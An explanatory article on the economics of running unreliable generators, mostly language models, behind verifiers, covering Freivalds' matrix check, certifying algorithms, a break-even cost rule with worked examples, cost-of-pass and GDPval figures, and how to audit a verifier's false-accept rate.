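# The economics of deploying unreliable models behind cheap verifiers

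## What it means to check an untrusted generator's answers

Generate-then-check is a way to get usable work from a system that is often wrong. An untrusted system, the generator, proposes an answer. A separate procedure, the verifier, accepts or rejects it, and only accepted answers are used. Today the generator is usually a language model, but it can also be a random search or an untested program. The verifier may be a program, a suite of tests, a second model or a person. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei describes Google's AlphaEvolve as a clever form of guess-and-check. One typical problem he gives is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. A short computation can determine whether the eleven hexagons fit, so nobody has to trust AlphaEvolve's proposals.

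The generator attempts an answer, and the verifier compares it with a specification, which states what counts as correct. If the verifier accepts the answer, the operator uses it. Otherwise the generator tries again, sometimes given the reason for the rejection. After some number of failures, the operator falls back on an expert, a slower method or the old design, or leaves the task undone. The arrangement saves money only if the attempts, the checks and the occasional fallback cost less than the work they replace.

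A generator that is often wrong can still be useful behind a reliable checker. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) considers a randomised algorithm that returns the right answer with probability at least 3/4 and may otherwise return anything. If the algorithm is rerun until an infallible checker accepts its answer, the result is always right and takes at most 4/3 runs on average. With a success probability of 1/100, the average would be 100 runs, but the accepted answer would still be correct. This calculation assumes that runs are independent and that the success probability holds for every input. Neither is guaranteed for a language model. On some tasks its chance of success may be zero, and more attempts would then only add to the cost, so a practical loop needs a fallback.

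The alternative is trusted computation, where confidence rests on the method and nobody checks the individual answers. That confidence is usually, but not always, deserved. In 1991 LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms, gained a program for deciding whether a graph (a set of points joined by lines) is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper with no lines crossing. The underlying algorithm was well known to be correct. Two years later, as McConnell and colleagues recount, a researcher sent LEDA's developers a graph that the program had classed as non-planar, together with a drawing of it without crossings. The developers needed some days to find the bug, which was in the implementation. The drawing exposed the mistake by giving evidence about one particular answer, whereas running the program again would not have helped. Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991), in *Checking Computations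 in Polylogarithmic Time*, raise the same worry about verifying any huge computation by repeating it, since the implementation may contain a systematic error.

### Why a check can be cheaper than a solution

Checking an answer often takes less work than finding it because finding it requires search. Someone solving a sudoku has to try many candidates against the constraints, but checking a finished grid only requires reading its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes once. Checking can also take less work when there is no search. Matrix multiplication involves none, yet checking the product takes far less computation than the multiplication itself.

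Suppose a generator receives two n × n matrices A and B and returns a matrix C, supposedly their product. The obvious check is to multiply A by B again, which takes about n³ multiplications by the schoolbook method and somewhat fewer by more complicated ones. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds described a test that avoids the product altogether:

1. Draw a random vector x, setting each entry to 0 or 1 by a coin flip.
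2. Compute Bx, then A(Bx), and separately Cx.
3. Accept if A(Bx) equals Cx, and reject otherwise.

Step 2 multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, using n² multiplications each time. For n = 1,000, one trial takes about three million multiplications, while redoing the original computation takes a billion.

A correct product always passes, because A(Bx) = (AB)x. A wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2. McConnell and colleagues prove this for matrices of zeros and ones with arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Let X = AB − C be the matrix of errors. The test accepts exactly when Xx = 0. If C is wrong, some row of X contains a 1, say in position j. Multiplying that row by x gives x<sub>j</sub> plus a sum of other entries of x. For any values of those other entries, exactly one of the two possible values of x<sub>j</sub> makes the total zero. The test therefore catches the error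 in this row half the time, and other wrong rows can only raise the chance of detection.

For example, let A have rows (1,1) and (0,1), and let B have rows (1,0) and (1,1). Modulo 2, their product has rows (0,1) and (1,1). Suppose the generator returns a matrix C with rows (0,1) and (1,0), so the last entry is wrong. If the coin flips give x = (0,1), then A(Bx) = (1,1) while Cx = (1,0), and the test rejects C. If they give x = (1,0), both sides equal (0,1) and the test misses the error. The test catches the error for two of the four possible vectors.

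Any verifier of this kind has two error rates. The false-accept rate, α, is the probability that it accepts a wrong answer, and the false-reject rate, β, is the probability that it rejects a correct one. For a single Freivalds trial, α is at most 1/2 and β is zero. With k independent trials, α falls to at most 1/2<sup>k</sup>, so twenty trials bring it below one in a million. For n = 1,000, those twenty trials use about 6% of the multiplications in the schoolbook method. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm* (Mascagni, Ji and Li, 2017) proposes a version that uses Gaussian random vectors to catch faults in numerical computing. Its α also shrinks geometrically with repetition.

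The test is unusually strong because the bound holds for every wrong product, even one an adversary picked, provided the generator commits to C before anyone draws x. Most verifiers in commercial use have no comparable guarantee. The α of a test suite or a human reviewer depends on the kinds of mistake the generator makes, so someone has to measure it.

### Program checkers and certificates

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a general theory of tests like this one, published in journal form as *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (1995). Their checker takes a program P, meant to compute some function f, and one input x. It may also run P on other inputs. If P is correct on all inputs, the checker must accept with high probability. If P's answer on x is wrong, the checker must reject with high probability. If P is right on x but wrong on some other input, the checker may do either.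 Acceptance applies only to the answer on x, so the user runs the check on every input. In ordinary testing, the user tries a program on inputs whose answers are already known, then trusts it on the rest.

Blum and Kannan mostly checked existing programs without modifying them. A certifying algorithm makes the verifier's work easier by returning evidence (a certificate or witness) with each answer. For example, a program might return 13 as the greatest common divisor of 221 and 91. Anyone can confirm that 13 divides both numbers, but a larger number might too. A certifying program would also return the equation 13 = 5 × 91 − 2 × 221. Any number that divides both 91 and 221 must divide the right-hand side, so it divides 13, and therefore no common divisor exceeds 13. The user can verify the answer with two divisions and a line of arithmetic, without knowing how the program found the 5 and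 the 2.

After the planarity bug, LEDA's developers made certificates a design principle. For a planar graph, the repaired program returned an embedding, which describes how to draw the graph without crossings. For a non-planar graph, it returned a part of the graph that forms one of two small patterns that cannot be drawn without crossings. Kuratowski's theorem guarantees that every non-planar graph contains such a pattern, but users don't need the theorem to check the answer, as long as they understand why neither pattern can be drawn without crossings.

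Producing certificates can add to an algorithm's running time. The developers' first certifying planarity test took time proportional to the square of the graph's size, while the uncertified test took time proportional to the size itself, and they needed a good while to close the gap. Even then, McConnell and colleagues put the running time of the certifying test at between two and ten times that of the uncertified one. For network flows and matchings, however, the best algorithms they knew of already produced certificates, and checking those took almost no time.

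Babai and colleagues showed early on that a buyer can spend far less on reliability by having the unreliable parts do slightly more work. In their construction, the generator rewrites its evidence in a special redundant form, which a small checker can then spot-check in time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the evidence's length. One dependable PC could then supervise many supercomputers running untested software. The construction has its own overheads, including the requirement that the input arrive in an error-correcting code. *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) goes further in theory, showing that under a suitable complexity assumption, every computation has a short certificate of its correctness. These results show what is possible in principle, but a buyer still has to find a generator that produces the certificate.

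### Sound, partial and judgmental verifiers

A sound verifier never accepts an answer that violates its specification. The divisor check is sound, and so is a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a formal proof) if it works as intended. Soundness doesn't require a verifier to accept correct answers, so one that rejected everything would be sound but useless. Freivalds' test is not quite sound because it can accept a wrong answer, but the user can make the probability of this as small as they like.

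A partial verifier checks only some of the properties a correct answer must have. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) uses the example of a faulty calculator that returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. Checking the last digit would catch 138 but passes 137. Casting out nines, which compares remainders after division by nine, catches 137 but passes 136. Together, the two checks miss only errors that are multiples of 90, so they give no protection against a generator whose errors happen to be multiples of 90. Software test suites have the same limitation on a larger scale, since they can show that a bug is present but not that the program has none.

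Judgmental verifiers are people or models who read an answer and form an opinion of it. They can handle tasks that have no formal specification, which is most tasks, but they accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones, with no guaranteed limit on how often. A language model may also fail to act on its own verdict. Kawada and Kellis tested twelve models, measuring separately whether each could judge a proposed answer and whether it then used that answer. On logical-constraint problems, models that had correctly rejected a wrong answer when asked about it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when they had to give an answer of their own. A model's ability to spot an error is therefore no protection if the same model also decides what happens next. It is safer to have ordinary software read the verdict and block rejected answers.

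Verifiers are also programs and can have bugs. In *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms*, Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2011) describe a checker for a matching problem, which they explain with a dating service that wants to arrange as many dates as possible without booking any client twice. An earlier published version of the checker didn't test whether a client appeared twice, so it would have accepted a double-booked list of the right length. To prevent such bugs, they used formal tools to prove the checker correct. This was feasible because the checker is short; they considered such proofs for complex algorithms out of reach at the time.

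Even a flawless verifier certifies only what its specification covers. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that returns 1, 2, 3 for every input satisfies it. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input, which is easy to forget and harder to check than the order. A check can also depend on assumptions about the input. A program that looks up a number in a sorted list can prove the number absent by pointing to two neighbouring entries, one smaller and one larger, but this proves nothing if the list was never sorted. Babai and colleagues insisted on error-correcting codes for a related reason, because without them a fast checker could accept a valid proof of a slightly different and therefore irrelevant theorem. In all these cases the verifier works correctly and the buyer still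 ends up with an escaped error, a wrong answer that passed the check and went into use.

### Where checking is cheap and where it is not

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking one solution takes seconds
- many solutions can go through the check at once
- the verdict tracks real quality closely
- the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them

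From these he concludes that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, which he calls verifier's law. He expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The law is about training, which may require checking an enormous number of attempts. A deployer can relax some of its requirements. An hour-long check may be worthwhile if the alternative is a week of an expert's time, and a yes-or-no verdict is often enough. It is much harder to do without agreement on what counts as a good answer and verdicts that track it.

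For some tasks, checking an answer is about as hard as producing one. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing script can take as long as writing one. For other tasks, checking takes longer than producing the answer. Wei's examples are checking the factual claims in an essay and testing a new diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli"), which would take years even though anyone can propose one in a second.

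The work needed to check an answer also depends on how soon the buyer needs the result. A priority queue is a data structure that stores items and returns the smallest on request. McConnell and colleagues show that a checker that catches every error immediately must do essentially as much work as the queue itself, whereas one that may report errors later adds only a small constant amount of work per operation. Late reporting is fine for a calculation that someone can rerun, but much less so for a payment that has already gone out.

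Buyers can sometimes make answers easier to check by investing beforehand. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a thorough set of test cases does much the same for a programming exercise. Writing them is a one-time expense, spread over every later answer.

### The objection that verification is not easier in general

The case for generate-then-check depends on checking being easier than producing, which is not true in general. Any beginner can write a computer program that eventually halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it halts.

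A buyer does not have to accept arbitrary programs. If it is unclear whether a program halts, the buyer can send it back and ask for one that plainly halts or comes with a proof that it does. Similarly, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recognising the result as a product of exactly two primes is very hard. It becomes easy if the seller supplies the primes. Refusing answers that are hard to check makes an otherwise impossible verification problem manageable. The drawback is that some refused answers will be correct, and each of these false rejections requires another attempt or use of the fallback.

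This seems right, and it covers much of what people want to buy, but it is weaker where an answer looks easy to check and isn't. A program can appear to halt on every input yet run forever on one that nobody thought of, and code can look secure yet contain a single hole. Because a generator needs only one place to hide a flaw, the checker has to cover them all. Defenders of verification answer that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody points to it, so the buyer can have a second system hunt for flaws and check only what it reports. That helps a good deal with the flaws the second system finds. If it finds none, the buyer still has no proof that the answer is sound, and how much confidence the empty search justifies depends on how good that system is at finding flaws.

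## Working out whether generate-then-check pays

Whether a generator and verifier cost less than the work they replace depends on these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| g | cost of one attempt by the generator |
| v | cost of one check |
| q | chance that an attempt is correct |
| α, β | false-accept and false-reject rates of the verifier |
| K | most attempts the operator allows |
| L | loss from one escaped error |
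| F | cost of the fallback |
| S, N | cost of building the verifier, and the number of tasks that share it |

A pilot run gives reasonable estimates of most of them. L is usually a guess, and α is easy to underestimate.

### The cost of one task

The verifier accepts an attempt that is correct and survives the check, which happens with probability q(1 − β), or one that is wrong and slips through, which happens with probability (1 − q)α. Together these make up the acceptance rate:

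a = q(1 − β) + (1 − q)α

The escaped-error share is the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong:

e = (1 − q)α / a

Now suppose that attempts are independent, although with a language model they seldom are. The operator always pays for one attempt, pays for a second with probability 1 − a, for a third with probability (1 − a)<sup>2</sup>, and so on up to K. The average number of attempts is the sum of these probabilities, [1 − (1 − a)<sup>K</sup>]/a, and each attempt costs g + v. With probability 1 − (1 − a)<sup>K</sup> the verifier accepts something, and the operator then bears an expected loss of eL. Otherwise the operator pays F. Adding each task's share of the cost of building the verifier gives:

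cost per task = S/N + [1 − (1 − a)<sup>K</sup>] × [(g + v)/a + eL] + (1 − a)<sup>K</sup> × F

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the same error share and, with no cap on retries, an average of 1/a attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) likewise splits the chance of getting a correct answer into the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer and the share of accepted answers that are correct. The cost should also include failed attempts. Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and colleagues (2026), in *LangSelect*, do this for a loop in which GPT-5 writes a program, runs the tests and tries at most three times. They count the cost of every token GPT-5 generates, including those in failed programs.

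### The break-even rule

Leave S/N aside for the moment, and let the fallback be the trusted method, which would cost F on every task if there were no loop. Write P for 1 − (1 − a)<sup>K</sup>, the chance that the verifier accepts something. The loop then costs P × [(g + v)/a + eL] + (1 − P) × F. Subtracting this from F gives the saving per task:

P × [F − (g + v)/a − eL]

P is positive whenever the verifier accepts anything at all, so the sign of the saving depends only on the bracket. Multiplying the bracket by a, and using ae = (1 − q)α, gives the condition for the loop to pay:

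aF > g + v + (1 − q)αL

The left side is the expected saving from one attempt, which spares the operator the trusted method with probability a. The right side is the attempt's expected cost, including the risk that it puts a wrong answer into use. K has dropped out, so allowing more attempts increases a loop's expected saving or loss but can't change one into the other.

L has to include all the costs of using a wrong answer. If somebody later discovers the error and redoes the task, the cost of redoing it belongs in L, because the left side already counts the accepted answer as a completed task.

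### A $40 task with four different verifiers

Suppose an expert does a task for $40. A generator attempts it for $0.50 and is right 30% of the time. The verifier never rejects a correct answer, so β = 0.

| Verifier | v | α | L | Expected saving per attempt | Expected cost per attempt | Pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound program | $0.50 | 0 | any | $12.00 | $1.00 | yes |
| Faultless human reviewer | $20.00 | 0 | any | $12.00 | $20.50 | no |
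| Program that misses 3% of errors | $0.50 | 0.03 | $1,000 | $12.84 | $22.00 | no |
| Program that misses 0.1% of errors | $0.50 | 0.001 | $1,000 | $12.03 | $1.70 | yes |

With the sound program, the expert's price matters more than any other factor. The loop breaks even at an acceptance rate of $1/$40, or 2.5%, so it would still be worth running if the generator were wrong 97 times in 100. At an acceptance rate of 30%, an accepted answer costs $3.33 on average. If the generator were half as accurate, each attempt would still save an expected $6 and cost $1.

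The loop doesn't pay even though the human reviewer makes no mistakes, because it takes more than three $20 reviews on average to get one accepted answer. The review cost, v, dominates. Even a free generator wouldn't make the loop pay, since each review costs more than the $12 it can be expected to save. The review would have to cost less than $11.50, or the generator would have to be right more than 51% of the time.

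The program that misses 3% of errors costs the same as the sound one, but seven attempts in ten are wrong, so 2.1% of all attempts put an error into use. At $1,000 each, these errors account for $21 of the $22 average cost per attempt. Of the accepted answers, 6.5% are wrong. The loop would pay if α were below 1.6%, or if an error cost less than $564. It would also pay if the generator were right 44% of the time, because fewer wrong answers would reach the verifier.

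Cutting α to 0.001 reduces the expected loss to $0.70, and the expert's price is again the main cost. The operator could pay up to $10.33 more for each of these better checks before the loop stopped being worthwhile. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives a similar rule for choosing among checks of increasing strength, in which an upgrade is worthwhile if its extra cost is less than the loss it prevents. The operator pays for the stronger check on every answer, including the many that didn't need it.

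Even the better program, which leaves 0.23% of accepted answers wrong, may be too weak if the $40 task is one step of a longer job. Zhao and colleagues show that if each step builds on the one before and every step has the same error share e, a chain of n steps goes wrong with probability 1 − (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>. For 100 steps, that is about 21%. An operator who prices steps separately therefore has to include in L the cost of spoiling every later step.

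### Fixed costs and the volume of work

Once the cost of building the verifier is counted, the loop pays only if the savings on N tasks exceed S:

N > S / (P × [F − (g + v)/a − eL])

With the sound program, the bracket is $40 − $3.33 = $36.67. Suppose the program cost $10,000 to build. If the operator allows one attempt per task, P is 0.3 and the average saving is $11 per task, so recovering the $10,000 takes at least 910 tasks. With up to five attempts, P rises to 0.83 and the saving to $30.50, so 328 tasks are enough. K therefore affects how many tasks are needed, although it had no effect on the break-even rule. If the bracket is negative, a larger N only increases the loss.

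N should include only the tasks that arrive before the verifier needs rebuilding. In *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*, Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026) spread the cost of adapting a model to BMW's documents over seven days, reasoning that the company's information changes and the work then has to be redone. A verifier for a stable problem, such as checking a matrix product, may last for decades, but a test suite for software that changes every week needs continual upkeep, and the cost of that upkeep belongs in v.

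### Cost-of-pass

The best-known published measure of this kind is simpler. In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) divide the cost of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds, which gives the expected cost of a correct answer, g/q. They then take the lower of this figure and the cost of a human expert, which they estimate at anywhere from a cent or two for adding a pair of two-digit numbers to $58 for a graduate-level science question. Cost-of-pass is the case of the formula above in which checking is free and perfect, attempts are unlimited, and the verifier already exists.

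The cost per attempt has to be divided by the success rate separately for each problem. OpenAI's o1 solved 72.5% of a set of competition mathematics problems at $0.52 an attempt, and dividing those overall figures gives about $0.72 per correct answer. Erol and colleagues arrive at $2.85, because o1's chance of success varied from problem to problem, and for problems it never solved they included the cost of an expert, up to $20. Even $2.85 is too low for a deployer, who in practice doesn't know beforehand which problems to send to the expert and so pays for the failed attempts first.

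Erol and colleagues also told a small model to answer multiple-choice science questions at random. Its cost-of-pass was $0.0002, against $8.07 for the best genuine entry. Guessing would be the cheapest way to get the answers if checks were free and perfect, but nobody can check a graduate-level science answer for nothing. If a check costs $1, four guesses and four checks come to about $4 per correct answer. On these questions, o1 averages 74% correct at $0.25 an attempt. With the same $1 check, that comes to about $1.70 per correct answer, assuming its chance of being right is the same on every question. Erol and colleagues acknowledge that their results leave out checking, losses from errors, waiting and fixed costs, and describe how to add them.

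Sturm and colleagues extend cost-of-pass with a charge for checking and a human fallback. Their user has no fixed cap on attempts, but retries with probability R after each failure and otherwise does the task by hand. Setting their formula equal to the cost of the human makes R cancel, just as K did, and leaves the same rule, that the chance of success times the human's cost must exceed the cost of an attempt and a check. They assume $1 for a human answer and $0.10 for a check, so even a free generator has to be right more than 10% of the time. One unadapted model did not satisfy the rule on questions about vehicle faults, where using it cost $1.43 per question, compared with $1 for a person.

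The most realistic prices come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025), which collected work tasks from professionals in 44 occupations. On 220 of these tasks, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes ($361) to do the work and 109 minutes ($86) to review a model's version. The models cost very little to run, so break-even acceptance is about $86/$361, or 24%. The paper's cost formula with a cap on attempts is the one above without S, α and L. The table shows the cost of the expert working alone divided by the cost of the loop, so the loop loses money when the figure is below 1.

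| Model | Acceptance rate | One attempt, then the expert | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.18 | 1.63 |

Allowing more attempts nearly doubles the cost of the work with GPT-4o but increases the savings with the other three models, as the break-even rule predicts. All four models are old, but the 24% threshold depends on the price of the review and would be much the same for a newer model. The test is also strict, because Patwardhan and colleagues count an answer as accepted only if a grader preferred it to the expert's own work. A buyer who needs only adequate work would accept more answers.

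GPT-5 is 474 times cheaper than the expert on generation cost alone, but only 1.18 to 1.63 times cheaper with review and rework. Even a perfect generator would be about 4 times cheaper, the value of F/(g + v), because the operator would still pay for one review per task.

### What checks and errors cost

When the verifier is an ordinary program, v can be close to zero. The verifier in *VERITYGATE* (2026) compares a model's statements with structured data. It checks an answer containing 14 claims in about nine microseconds, while generating the answer costs between $0.001 and $0.05. For checking citations, *HALLMARK* (2026) puts rule-based tools at a fraction of a cent per entry and a single call to a language model at a few cents. Letting the model use tools multiplies its price by two to five without a matching gain in accuracy.

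A language model used as the verifier can cost nearly as much as the generator. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra check its own arithmetic, checking a step used 87% as many tokens as solving it. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), coding agents that verified every one of their own steps cost 3.0 to 3.9 times as much as agents that verified none. Catching mistakes early can shorten a run, but runs would have had to be about two-thirds shorter to offset the added cost, and the largest reductions observed were 17% and 19%. Checking every step therefore pays only if it prevents losses greater than the added cost.

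L is harder to estimate. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, define it as the most a user would pay to avoid one error. For medical diagnosis, they take $500,000 as the average malpractice payout and estimate that one error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, which gives $333 per error, but the same passage also gives a figure of about $1,000. In the $40 example, the program that misses 3% of errors is worth using at $333 but not at $1,000. Both figures count only what the doctor's side pays out, so they omit harm to patients who never sue. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that when AI does meaningful human work, the cost of its errors probably far exceeds the cost of running it, and that buyers should usually take the most capable model available. The $21 of expected loss beside $1 of generation and checking fits that view, but a sound verifier makes the argument for an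 expensive generator much weaker.

An operator who can't estimate L can solve for its break-even value instead, and then judge whether an error costs more or less than that. This is often easier than estimating the cost outright. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calls this value the break-even defect cost and defines it as the time a tool saves per task divided by the extra errors it lets through per task. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and adds three errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix. The $564 in the example above is the same quantity in dollars.

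This also lets us test the GDPval savings, which leave out L. Other experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing answers as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, which is about 1.8% of all its answers. Under the break-even rule, GPT-5 has a margin of $54 per attempt. If reviewers passed one in ten of the catastrophic answers, an average loss of about $30,000 per passed answer would erase that margin. A wrong diagnosis could easily cost more than that, though a bad slide deck probably wouldn't.

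### When the trusted method errs, or there isn't one

So far we have assumed that the expert is never wrong. If the trusted method is wrong with probability t, and its errors cost as much as the generator's, its true cost is F + tL, which replaces F throughout. In the example with α = 0.03 and L = $1,000, the loop starts to save money once the expert is wrong more than 2.9% of the time. At that rate, the loop's accepted answers are still wrong more than twice as often as the expert's, but each costs about $37 less to produce, which just covers the extra errors. Lijo's measure allows for expert error because it counts only the errors the tool adds beyond those people already make, but it requires someone to audit the experts' work as carefully as the machine's. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't include errors in the human work or the cost of reviewing it, and both omissions make the models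 look worse than they should.

Some tasks have no trusted method, as with the hexagon packings that AlphaEvolve improved. If every attempt fails, the operator goes without a solution, so F becomes the value of having one. L must include that value too, since a wrong answer doesn't provide it either. With a sound verifier, a cost of $1 per attempt and a solution worth $10,000, trying is worthwhile if more than one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. But nobody knows q for an unsolved problem, and it may be zero.

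If the verifier is imperfect, the best choice can be to make no attempts at all, even when computing is free. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write short programs, accepted those that passed a basic set of tests, and then used a much larger set to find the wrong ones. They assigned a value of 1 to a correct program, a penalty of some multiple of that to a wrong one, and 0 if no program passed. Their figures for the small model Llama 3.1 8B imply that about 56% of its attempts were correct and another 11% were wrong but accepted. A single attempt is then worth making only if a wrong program does less than about five times as much harm as a correct one does good. When the harm was ten times the good, the best number of attempts was zero for almost every model they considered.

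### When waiting is expensive

Delay enters the rule as another price. If each minute of waiting costs w, an attempt and its check take t₁ minutes, and the trusted method takes t₂, the loop pays when:

a(F + wt₂) > g + v + wt₁ + (1 − q)αL

If only waiting time matters, the condition reduces to at₂ > t₁, so an attempt and its check must take less than a fraction a of the time the trusted method needs. On the GDPval tasks, t₁/t₂ is 109/404, so the acceptance rate must exceed 27% to save time, slightly more than the 24% needed to save money. A model with an acceptance rate of 25% would therefore save money but slow the work down.

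The cost of delay can also change which generator to choose. On hard mathematics questions, Zellinger and Thomson found that if waiting cost nothing, slower reasoning models were worth using once an error cost more than $0.01. If waiting cost $10 per minute, they were worth using only once an error cost $10. Running several attempts at once shortens the wait, but the operator then pays for attempts that a one-at-a-time loop would not have made.

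Nearly all of the delay comes from the generator when the verifier is a program, but when a person does the checking, the limit is usually that person's working hours. *NOVA* (2026) makes the general point that when checking costs far more than generating, the rate of useful results depends mainly on how much the verifier can check. At 109 minutes a review, one expert can check about 4.4 of the GDPval answers in eight hours, and at GPT-5's acceptance rate 1.7 of them will pass. The same expert working without the model would finish 1.2 tasks in that time.

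## Measuring what the verifier lets through

An operator can calculate the acceptance rate a from the logs of a pilot run, but not the false-accept rate α, because the logs don't show which accepted answers are wrong. Finding those requires an oracle, an independent judge of correctness that is more reliable than the verifier but too expensive to use on every answer. The oracle might be an expert who spends an hour on each answer, or a test suite many times larger than the one in daily use.

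### Auditing accepted and rejected answers

The operator draws a random sample of accepted answers and has the oracle judge them. The share that turn out wrong is an estimate of e. Another random sample, this time of rejected answers, shows how many correct ones the verifier threw away. Suppose the verifier accepted 3,200 of 10,000 attempts, and an expert finds 12 errors among 400 accepted answers and 10 correct answers among 200 rejected ones. Scaling each sample up to the group it came from gives:

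| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,104 | 340 | 3,444 |
| Wrong | 96 | 6,460 | 6,556 |

So e is 96/3,200, or 3%, α is 96/6,556, about 1.5%, and β is 340/3,444, about 10%. The samples must be scaled separately because the expert checked one in 8 accepted answers but only one in 34 rejected answers. Sometimes the oracle can't decide whether an answer is defective. For these cases, *KernelAudit* (2026), an audit of verifiers for AI-written GPU kernels (small programs that run on graphics chips), gives two intervals for each error rate, one counting undecided cases as clean and the other counting them as defective.

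Knowing e is enough to decide whether to run the loop, because the expected loss per attempt in the break-even rule, (1 − q)αL, equals aeL. Auditing rejected answers is still worth doing, since a verifier that rejects good work makes the generator look worse than it is. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a test suite for coding agents in which an audit found 28 defects, of which 24 caused false rejections and 2 caused false accepts. The researchers had at first blamed the model in all but one case.

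People who act as the oracle should judge without knowing the verdict they are auditing. In *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026), three reviewers examined 400 items drawn at random from the 6,913 that an automatic process had accepted. Each reviewer judged alone, without seeing the models' judgments, before the three discussed their disagreements.

Oracles also make mistakes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) used a suite of about 105 tests per task to audit programs that had passed a suite of about three. The larger suite failed 2,821 of the accepted attempts, but on closer examination only 48% of those were definitely wrong. Many of the others had failed because a test was mistaken, an input broke the rules of the task, or the program ran out of time. An operator who trusted the larger suite would have put e at about twice its true value. The 48% figure came after four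 rounds of written rules, the first of which had given 69%.

### How many answers to audit

Suppose an audit of n accepted answers finds no errors. If the true error share is e, the chance of this is (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper limit on e is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* derives the same formula for drug trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. For n above about 30, the limit is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A clean audit of 300 answers therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that at most about 1% of accepted answers are wrong.

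Whether 1% is good enough depends on L. The loop pays if e is below [F − (g + v)/a]/L, so a clean audit can establish that it pays only if n is at least 3L/[F − (g + v)/a]. For the $40 task with $1 attempts and an acceptance rate of 30%, the bracket is $36.67. If the oracle is the same $40 expert, the audit costs:

| Loss per escaped error | Highest e at which the loop pays | Clean audits needed | Cost of the audit |
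|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 3.7% | 82 | $3,300 |
| $10,000 | 0.37% | 820 | $33,000 |
| $100,000 | 0.037% | 8,200 | $330,000 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.0037% | 82,000 | $3.3 million |

The cost of the audit belongs in S, along with the cost of building the verifier. At $100,000 per error, the loop would have to produce about 9,000 accepted answers to recover the cost of the audit, even if none of them were wrong. Testing alone is therefore a poor way to justify a verifier when errors are rare and ruinous. A mathematical bound on α, like the one for Freivalds' test, avoids this expense.

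The sample sizes in the table are also minimums, because they assume the audit finds no errors. If the true error share is a third of the limit, the chance of finding none is only 37%. One error in the sample raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n, so it is sensible to plan for a larger sample than the table gives.

Finding nothing is also weak evidence if the search was poor. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging drug safety, recommends asking how thoroughly harms were looked for as well as how many patients took part. If the oracle catches only a fraction d of the errors, the limit becomes 3/(dn), so a reviewer who notices half of them must check twice as many answers to reach the same limit.

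The 3/n rule also assumes independent draws from the population that matters. In Zhang's audit, many of the false accepts came from the same tasks, so the 95% interval around the 48% runs from 36% to 61%. Treating the 2,821 attempts as independent would have given an interval less than 4 points wide. A low overall error rate can also hide a high one in a subgroup. The verifier in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) made three false accepts and six false rejections in 1,200 audit cases, but all six false rejections came from a group of 24 valid geometric outputs, a quarter of that group. As *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials, the 3/n rule applies to subgroups too. If only 30 of 300 clean answers come from one kind of task, the limit for that kind is 10%.

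Estimating α directly requires wrong answers. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) recommends about 100 known cases for measuring how often a detector catches a fault. If the true rate is around 85%, 100 cases give an estimate within about 8.5 percentage points. To find 100 errors, the oracle has to judge about 200 attempts if the generator is wrong half the time, and about 5,000 if it is wrong 2% of the time.

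### What happened when models retried against weak tests

The 2024 programming experiments by Stroebl and colleagues established this kind of measurement. Their basic tests came with HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises, and the extended suites HumanEval+ and MBPP+ served as the oracle. They used at least 200 attempts per HumanEval exercise and 50 per MBPP exercise from each model. The models included GPT-4o, the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, Cohere's Command models and Phi-3, as well as older ones such as Vicuna 7B and CodeGen.

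In one exercise, the program must return the positive numbers in a list. A model's program converted every number to an integer and still passed, because the original tests contained only integers. It failed the extended suite, which included decimals.

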